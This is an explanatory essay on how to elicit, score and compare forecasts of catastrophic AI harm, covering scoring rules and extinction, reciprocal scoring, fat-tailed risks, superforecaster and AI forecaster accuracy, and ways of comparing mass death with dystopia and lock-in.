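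This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. The weight $w(y)$ is now zero for extinction and one for everything else, so by the formula, forecasters get the best expected score by removing extinction from their distribution and scaling up the rest. Someone who believes 90%, 9% and 1% would score best by reporting 90.9%, 9.1% and zero.

Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper if the analyst checks only a few forecasts, because this multiplies all expected penalties by the same number. But the chance of checking must not depend on the outcome, and with extinction it does, because no one would be left to check. Many of today's forecasters also won't live to collect a reward for forecasts about 2100.

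In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two colleagues argued that forecasting tournaments should also test how well people predict one another's judgements.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer. For a severity distribution, each person could predict the other group's median forecast for each severity threshold, including extinction.

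Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may coordinate on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. If the other two have settled on any of these answers, the third gains nothing by changing. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work regardless, and if they all expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

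In their main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasts. A second group was scored reciprocally, with prizes that depended on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes were random. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against the truth. On a standardized measure of error in people's median estimates, where lower is better, the typical scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-prize group.

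Lehmann objects that this tested something easier than the full method. The participants had to match the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably trusted to be close to the truth, and might have behaved differently if they had been predicting the forecasts of people like themselves.

We also learn little about tails from the experiment. Participants gave five quantiles for each quantity, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61) on a measure that used all five. That measure summed the squared distances between each quantile and the true value, which isn't proper for quantiles, because someone trying to minimize it should give their mean for all five. A difference on this measure could therefore come from wider ranges as easily as from worse ones.

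The better evidence for rare events comes from a study by Atanasov and colleagues that Lehmann reviews. They scored people's forecasts of low-probability events against other forecasters' combined estimates. Compared with offering no incentive, this improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

### The danger of conformity

A system that rewards people for predicting the group can discourage them from saying what only they know. Lehmann's example is a game in which two players score points by labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

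Karger and colleagues address this problem with large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure but important article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. But the score depends on the other team's median, so whoever finds the article also has to persuade many teammates that it matters. This is a serious weakness for forecasts of extinction, where a well-founded warning may start as a minority view. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1% will score best by saying 1%.

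The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. It used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Hadshar, writing with the tournament's organizers, reports that people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to see less risk.

| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | A tenth of humanity dead | Extinction |
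|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scores | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth on reciprocal scores | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting the world, this is a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

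More complicated methods have not solved the problem. In one well-known proposal, the Bayesian Truth Serum, people give their own answers and predict everyone else's, and they are rewarded for answers that are more common than the group predicted. This gives someone with an unpopular view more reason to state it. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. In one experiment with a related method, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

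Researchers who test the Truth Serum usually don't explain it. They tell people that honesty will earn them the most, and that seems to work. In one study, people given this assurance said they would donate 47% of their earnings, close to the 44% that others donated when the money was real, while people without it said 77%. But the assurance can be false, since the reward depends on what everyone else does. Being honest about donations is also much easier than making a careful estimate of a rare catastrophe.

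### Leaving the verdict to a later panel

Some outcomes will leave people alive to judge them but have no agreed measure. For these, a forecaster could predict how a panel of experts will later describe the situation. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report from LEAP, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) did this for the speed of AI progress. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030.

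On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario, but the researchers corrected the text after readers objected.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The survey penalized squared error, so 36% is the forecaster's best answer. If it had penalized absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

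The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal suspects that many people instead answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted doing this. The researchers defended the format because it produces forecasts they can score, and because they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any individual's. They also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability, then asking a separate question about the panel that researchers can score.

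The same pair of questions could work for harms that are hard to define, such as whether AI has disempowered most people by 2050. But experts living under an AI-backed dictatorship might not be free to say so, and the method wouldn't work for extinction.

### Scoring lower thresholds instead

The most practical substitute may be to score the part of the exceedance curve that researchers can check against events. In its ninth LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller AI harm event as well as a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If the smaller event happens, researchers can score forecasts of it without waiting for the larger one.

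Questions about each coming year would provide evidence faster. If one forecaster gives a 30% yearly chance of an AI accident with at least 100 deaths and another gives 10%, about nine years without such an accident would favour the lower forecast by ten to one. If the forecasts were 1% and 0.1%, it would take 254 such years. The probability of reaching a lower threshold is also an upper limit on the probability of reaching any higher one.

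Groups that disagree can score equally well on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so even if skill at forecasting small events carries over to large ones, their scores give no reason to prefer either group's forecast of extinction.

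Forecasters can also agree about every threshold that events will settle and still disagree about the worst outcomes, as the two experts in the opening example do. Conditional questions would partly address this problem. For example, researchers could ask for the chance that an AI incident that kills at least 10 people will kill at least 100, and score the answers each time an incident reaches 10 deaths. Scoring only those incidents is legitimate because the forecasts are conditional on at least 10 deaths. With enough incidents, researchers could use the scores to see who best judges how often small disasters grow, at least up to the largest size that has occurred several times.

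## How far can judgements about the extreme tail be trusted?

Scores can show who judges small disasters well, but not who is right about harms far larger than any that have happened. The extreme tail of a severity distribution depends on judgement, and some critics think these judgements are nearly worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments should not base policy on them.

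### No reference class, theory or record

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, by deriving it from a tested theory, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these involved a superintelligent machine, so they are weak evidence about whether people could build one or would lose control of it.

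A theory can help estimate the risk of events nobody has seen, such as an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and how governments respond, and no tested model covers either.

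Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions would help, because overestimating the probability of very unlikely events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who states the true probability of every event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

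Those numbers depend heavily on the setup, in which both forecasters are equally good on 99% of the events, and luck on these outweighs the small difference on the rest. If instead both answer the same questions, and every event has a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions are enough to tell them apart with either score. So researchers could find out who exaggerates rare events in general, but not whether someone who is good at judging rare floods or coups is also good at judging extinction from AI, which makes the lack of a reference class the harder problem.

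The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains why that problem affects personal beliefs as well as statistics. Before giving a probability for a one-off event, a forecaster has to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction from AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or an unprecedented change in intelligence. Each description leads to a different probability, and the evidence doesn't determine which is right. The essay also argues that no outcome could refute a 30% chance of doom, since survival is consistent with the other 70%.

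A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was accurate, even one as ordinary as a 30% chance of rain. We can check weather forecasters because they make hundreds of similar forecasts. The Cosmos Institute accepts this, but denies that a good record of forecasting elections shows that someone can forecast extinction. Harford makes a similar point about the usual way to test forecasters, which is to set a deadline and wait.

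### Would a full distribution help?

A severity distribution could make the problem of unreliable tail judgements worse. Someone with no good basis for estimating one probability has no better basis for estimating five, and a table of five guesses may look more scientific than a single guess.

But some of the five numbers have better support than others. Researchers can check forecasts of smaller accidents, and Harford notes that people might learn something from these about larger ones. A forecaster who gives a whole exceedance curve, rather than only a probability of extinction, therefore makes some claims that events can refute. The tail is still a guess, so the forecaster should say where on the curve the evidence ends.

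Even an accurate distribution can leave out what a planner needs. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hardly considered what form the computers would take. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops. Likewise, a government can't tell from a 1% chance of a billion deaths whether to prepare for an engineered virus or a failed power grid.

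Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, answers the critics in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger points out that officials who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Published estimates give people something specific to disagree with. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s for a similar reason. But Karger also says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," and doesn't vouch for the numbers.

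This argument supports publishing estimates more strongly than it supports using them in calculations. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but a true reduction of 0.01% would make the answer ten times smaller, and it's doubtful that anyone could tell the two reductions apart.

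Unreliable estimates are also a problem for people who oppose restrictions on AI. If nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those who want to limit people's freedom have to justify it. This reply rests on a principle about government rather than a finding about probability, so someone who thinks companies should have to prove their products safe could be equally unsure of the risk and reach the opposite conclusion.

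### One chance in 30 million

How researchers ask about a small probability can affect the answer more than who they ask. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance".

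| Median forecast by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while one chance in 30 million means about 270. The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so we can't tell which made the difference. The examples of rare events may have lowered people's answers, and a percentage scale may have raised them. Either way, most of these people probably didn't have a settled probability in mind.

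The follow-up tested only the public. Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, since many experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker, it could still change their estimates several hundredfold.

A logarithmic slider would give small probabilities more room, but might introduce its own anchor. On a slider from certainty down to one in a billion, the midpoint is about one in 32,000. Someone with no firm view might choose a point near the middle, as they might choose 50% on an ordinary scale.

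Whole percentages, like the chips used in some elicitation methods, are too coarse for small probabilities. Rounding a 0.3% chance of extinction to 0% or 1% changes the expected deaths from 24 million to zero or 80 million. Researchers found that rounding 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to coarser values lost useful information, and that skilled and trained forecasters tended to lose more. But the result didn't depend on forecasts near 0% or 100%, so we can't infer from it whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

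The institute has also compared bins with quantiles. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate, using five bins for some questions and five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for others. Quantiles measured people's skill more consistently. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the first and last with quantiles, and 17% with bins.

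Part of the gap may come from scoring. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that scores for bins bunch together when the outcome is close to what people expected. Some participants also gave quantiles in an impossible order, such as a 25% value above the 75% value. Since the highest quantile was 95%, the experiment doesn't show which format is better for a harm with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

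The choice of bins can suggest answers. Schmidt (2019) proposes avoiding this by asking people for several point predictions under different penalties, so that they never see preset ranges or have to state a probability. But nobody could collect the penalties if humanity went extinct. A simpler precaution is to draw the bins in two ways, show each version to a random half of the respondents, and publish both sets of answers. Readers could then see whether the probability given to a billion deaths depends on the number of bins above a million.

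### How rare events can carry most of the harm

Small errors in the tail matter most when the tail is "fat", meaning that probability falls so slowly with size that rare, enormous events account for much of the expected harm. Wars and pandemics have fat tails, while human height has a thin one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

Suppose an AI accident kills at least 100 people, and the chance that it kills at least $n$ is

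$$P(N \ge n) = \left(\frac{100}{n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

up to a limit of eight billion. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. If it is 0.5, a toll 100 times as large is ten times less likely.

| Deaths | Chance that an accident is at least this large | Share of expected deaths from accidents at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10% | more than 99.9% |
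| 1 million | 1% | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 94% |
| 1 billion | 0.03% | 82% |

The expected toll is about 1.8 million deaths per accident, although 99% of accidents kill fewer than a million people. The accidents that matter most are the 1% that kill a million or more, and someone who watched a hundred accidents could easily see none of them.

The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that yes-or-no forecasts say little about such harms. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the expected harm from events above a threshold $K$:

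$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x \, dx$$

Here $P_K$ is the probability of exceeding the threshold. The first term is that probability multiplied by the harm at the threshold. The second is the area under the exceedance curve beyond the threshold, which a yes-or-no forecast leaves out. In the example, the chance of at least 100 million deaths is 0.1%, so the first term is 100,000 deaths. The two terms together come to about 1.7 million, 17 times as much.

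The probability of a catastrophe can fall while the expected harm rises, because disasters above the threshold can become rarer but much larger. Someone who correctly judges that a catastrophe has become less likely could therefore be wrong to conclude that the expected harm has fallen.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects to words like "collapse" and "disaster" because a fat-tailed harm has no typical size. With a tail index of 1.15, events above any high threshold average about 7.7 times that threshold. If the index is 1 or less and the harm has no upper limit, the average is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put the index for pandemics and wars below 1.

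Taleb argues that matching an open-ended harm would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. But deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Eight thresholds from 100 to a billion deaths, each ten times the last, would give the size of any disaster above 100 deaths to within a factor of ten. If the probabilities were right, they would also give the expected deaths from such disasters to within a factor of ten. Taleb's argument is therefore strong against a single p(doom) but much weaker against a series of thresholds.

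The bigger difficulty is getting the probabilities right. Taleb and colleagues want risk managers to estimate the shape of the whole tail, preferably with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from large observed events to larger ones. This method requires data. If 25 AI accidents gave a best estimate of 0.5 for the tail index, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Expected deaths per accident could then be anywhere from about 78,000 to 49 million. Even that range assumes that one formula holds from a hundred deaths to eight billion, and no number of small accidents could confirm that assumption.

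The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, disputes part of this. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that their tournaments were never meant to measure tails. The organizers chose questions that would be settled soon, to give forecasters quick feedback, and events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance, to avoid questions that were too easy or too hard. Tetlock and colleagues accept that training may help less as events get rarer, and perhaps eventually hardly at all, but nobody had tested how rare events must be before that happens.

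Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution requires probabilities. Someone who wants to guard against pandemics but not against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth, has already judged pandemics the more likely danger. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. Tetlock and colleagues recommend continuous distributions for tail risks, and Taleb largely agrees, but they disagree about whether human judgement can supply those distributions.

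### What the resolved questions show

Crowds forecast ordinary questions well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some highly consequential areas.

*Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of rare changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help people forecast rare events decades ahead, but only on some topics, and it's hard to know in advance whether AI is one of them.

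The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives more direct evidence, because four of the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 were about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
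| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. A single burst of progress could have caused all four results, so they are closer to one mistake than four. The experts also weren't better at forecasting technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, and the experts were more so.

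Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A formula that always predicts no catastrophe scores well on such questions, but it would miss a catastrophe if one occurred.

The errors about AI would affect how far we can trust the tail estimates if superforecasters see little risk because they expect slow progress. In LEAP, the institute's later survey, experts thought catastrophe much more likely if progress is rapid. But people's short-range accuracy in the tournament was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

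Another of the institute's projects, which brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk, suggests that expectations about progress explain only part of the disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Yet Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The groups looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The best one they found would narrow the initial 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

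The concerned group and the sceptics were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when a disaster would happen, and no test before 2030 is likely to settle that.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. This suggests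 that how well people forecast AI's capabilities is a poor guide to how well they forecast its effects, and a severity distribution requires both kinds of forecast.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's test, takes some questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute cited this progress when it launched its dashboard of AI forecasts of catastrophic risk.

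The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 20 questions each, with an average of eight forecasts per question. The institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts to compare superforecasters with today's AI systems, and acknowledges that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. Its first complaint is also overstated, because about halfway through, participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts. A newer contest without the old baseline also had a close result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters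 beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Good Judgment's other objection, which bears more directly on the tail, is that the AI systems see the current market price on market questions and may largely copy it. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median was among those that came closest, but it didn't reliably beat the price either. For extinction there is no informative price to copy, because nobody could collect on a correct bet.

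Good scores on ForecastBench also come from looking up data and working out how often similar events have happened, which AI systems do very well. Neither skill helps much with forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe. AI forecasters have also shared the human blind spot about AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

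AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions, which scenario trees depend on. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and count how often each outcome occurs. With enough runs, they could also check forecasts of outcomes that happen once in a thousand games, though only in a world whose rules stay the same.

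## How can mass death, dystopia and lock-in be compared?

Even a perfect forecast of deaths would leave out much of what people fear from AI. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship takes over the world and kills 50 million people, while everyone else lives under constant surveillance. In another future, an AI-designed virus kills 800 million people, and society recovers quickly. Measured by deaths, the pandemic is 16 times worse.

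A death toll doesn't reflect how bad life is under the dictatorship or how long it lasts, and most people would want to know both before accepting that ranking. Suppose each person who dies loses 40 years of life, and a year under the dictatorship is worth half as much to a person as an ordinary year. The pandemic then causes a loss of 32 billion years of life. The dictatorship causes a loss of 2 billion through deaths, plus the equivalent of 4 billion for every year it rules eight billion people, so it becomes the worse of the two after seven and a half years. If a year under it is worth 95% of an ordinary year, it becomes worse after 75 years.

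### Classifying the worst outcomes

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. The paper classes existential risks as global and terminal, unlike a stolen car (personal and endurable), a genocide (local and terminal) or the thinning of the ozone layer (global and endurable).

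Bostrom's "terminal" category includes some outcomes that people survive. He counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for the prisoner, who can't recover the life they wanted. By that reasoning, a permanent world dictatorship belongs in the same category as extinction. If people could eventually overthrow the dictatorship, it would be endurable, like damage to the ozone layer. The intensity axis therefore combines how much people suffer with whether they can recover.

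A later version of the grid, by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, has a similar problem on its other axis, scope, where it adds "transgenerational" as a fourth category. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that the first three categories describe a harm's spread in space, while the fourth describes its extent in time. Duration needs its own axis because a global harm can be over in a week and a local one can last for centuries.

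Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome, which can be extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but can never rebuild civilization. An unrecoverable dystopia has "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord's example of collapse was a catastrophe that also ruins the environment. *Existential catastrophe*, an online reference entry, requires an existential catastrophe to be global and irreversible, which would exclude most collapses. The pandemic that kills 800 million people is therefore not an existential catastrophe, but the dictatorship that kills 50 million is one if it never ends.

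This classification separates permanent losses from temporary ones without ranking the permanent ones. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as having little or no value, which would make it about as bad as extinction. But a future could also be worse than extinction, for example if most people in it suffered so much that they would rather not be alive. Researchers call the most extreme cases, with suffering on an astronomical scale, s-risks (short for suffering risks). A scale that ends at "everyone dies" leaves them out, but some versions of Bostrom's grid include a "hellish" severity that can cover them.

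Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses four broad approaches, the first of which defines it as human extinction.

### Lock-in as a matter of time

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), define an important feature of the long-run future as becoming locked in at a certain time if several possibilities were open before then and far fewer have a realistic chance afterwards. *What is lock-in* quotes a simpler definition, that something is locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time.

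Ord defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who could make the change. If a dictator's AI guards have the power to end the regime but were designed never to use it, it's unclear whether change is impossible.

None of these definitions includes harm. Extinction is locked in, but basic human rights could be locked in too, and Finnveden and colleagues think that might be good. A war could kill a billion people without locking anything in. The importance of lock-in depends on what gets locked in. A small loss that repeats every year forever can add up to more than a huge loss that happens once.

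The MIT FutureTech definitions put lock-in one level of harm above an authoritarian takeover, so two equally cruel regimes could fall into different levels because one would last longer.

Reversibility also comes in degrees. If a regime has a constant 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average and has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the regime lasts 1,000 years on average and has a 90% chance of lasting a century. A forecaster can express such beliefs by giving quantiles for the number of years until the regime ends, without anyone having to decide how long counts as permanent.

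Past dictatorships are a poor guide to these numbers. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, and many other regimes have ended in coups or changed when a leader died. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove all these causes of change. Digital copies could preserve a regime's goals without errors. AI soldiers and officials wouldn't grow old and might never rebel. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing.

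They claim only that this is feasible, and barely discuss how likely it is. They also admit that they can't identify and rule out every way an AI's values might drift. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of a series of essays arguing that this century may shape the very long run, and calls the blog's own main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Forecasts of how long an AI-backed regime would last probably rest on even less evidence than forecasts of deaths. Lock-in may also have no clear moment to forecast, because a regime could first make itself stable for a few decades and then extend that over time.

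### One outcome, three measures

To compare ways of measuring harm, suppose the dictatorship has an 80% chance of falling after 30 years and a 20% chance of lasting at least 1,000. As before, each death means 40 lost years of life, and a year under the regime is worth half an ordinary year.

One option is to put everything on a single scale of value lost, where extinction is 100%. If we count the next 1,000 years and assume a population of eight billion, there are 8 trillion years of life to lose.

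- The pandemic loses 32 billion of them, or 0.4%.
- The dictatorship loses 1.5% if it falls after 30 years and 50% if it lasts.
- Its expected loss is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 11.2%.

The dictatorship is now 28 times as bad as the pandemic, and almost 90% of its expected loss comes from the one-in-five chance that it lasts. Losses can also exceed 100%. If each year under the regime were half as bad as an ordinary year is good, a regime that lasted the full 1,000 years would cause a loss of about 150%, which is worse than extinction.

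But these results depend on choices that can't be seen in a single number. If we counted only the next 100 years, the dictatorship would be less than six times as bad as the pandemic.

Exchange rates make some of the choices explicit by converting every harm into a common unit, such as deaths. On the assumptions above, 80 years of life under the regime count as one death. The regime lasts 224 years on average within the 1,000 years we are counting, so its expected harm equals about 22 billion deaths. The total exceeds the world's population because it includes harm to people who haven't been born yet.

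The ranking may not depend on an exact exchange rate, which helps because few people could defend the figure of 80 years. The dictatorship is worse than the pandemic at any rate below about 2,400 years per death, so someone who can't choose between 80 and 800 would still get the same ranking. If the regime were certain to fall after 30 years, the limit would be only 320, and the ranking would depend on which of the two figures they chose.

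The MIT definitions also imply an exchange rate, because they put lock-in at the same level as a million deaths. If a locked-in regime ruled eight billion people for a century, equating it with a million deaths would mean that 800,000 person-years under the regime matter as much as one death. Saeri and colleagues think 100 million deaths may be a closer match, which would lower the figure to 8,000 person-years. The true rate is less clear, because the top level is open-ended and the regime might control only one country.

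The last option is to leave the harms in their own units and give a separate distribution for each.

| | Dictatorship | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 million | 800 million |
| A year of a survivor's life, compared with an ordinary year | Half as good | Nearly as good |
| People who can vote their rulers out | None | As many as before |
| Duration | 80% chance of 30 years, 20% chance of 1,000 or more | A few years |

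This keeps the most information, but it ranks two outcomes only when one is worse on every row. It also requires asking how likely the harms are to occur together. A 10% chance of mass death and a 10% chance of lock-in could describe the same 10% of futures or two separate sets, and the separate curves would be the same in both cases. A forecaster could distinguish these cases by also giving the chance of lock-in if mass death occurs.

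Separate distributions are the best thing to elicit, because an analyst can calculate the other two measures from them but can't recover the distributions from a single figure. However, they require many more questions, so a short list of complete outcomes may suit a busy panel better.

### What forecasters have answered so far

The Forecasting Research Institute used such a list in its 2023 adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, but the main question left out dystopia. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines an "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but couldn't find a satisfactory test for unrecoverable dystopia.

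That choice affected the answers. One concerned participant lowered their probability of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't die out soon afterwards. A reader who saw only the numbers would think this person had become more optimistic.

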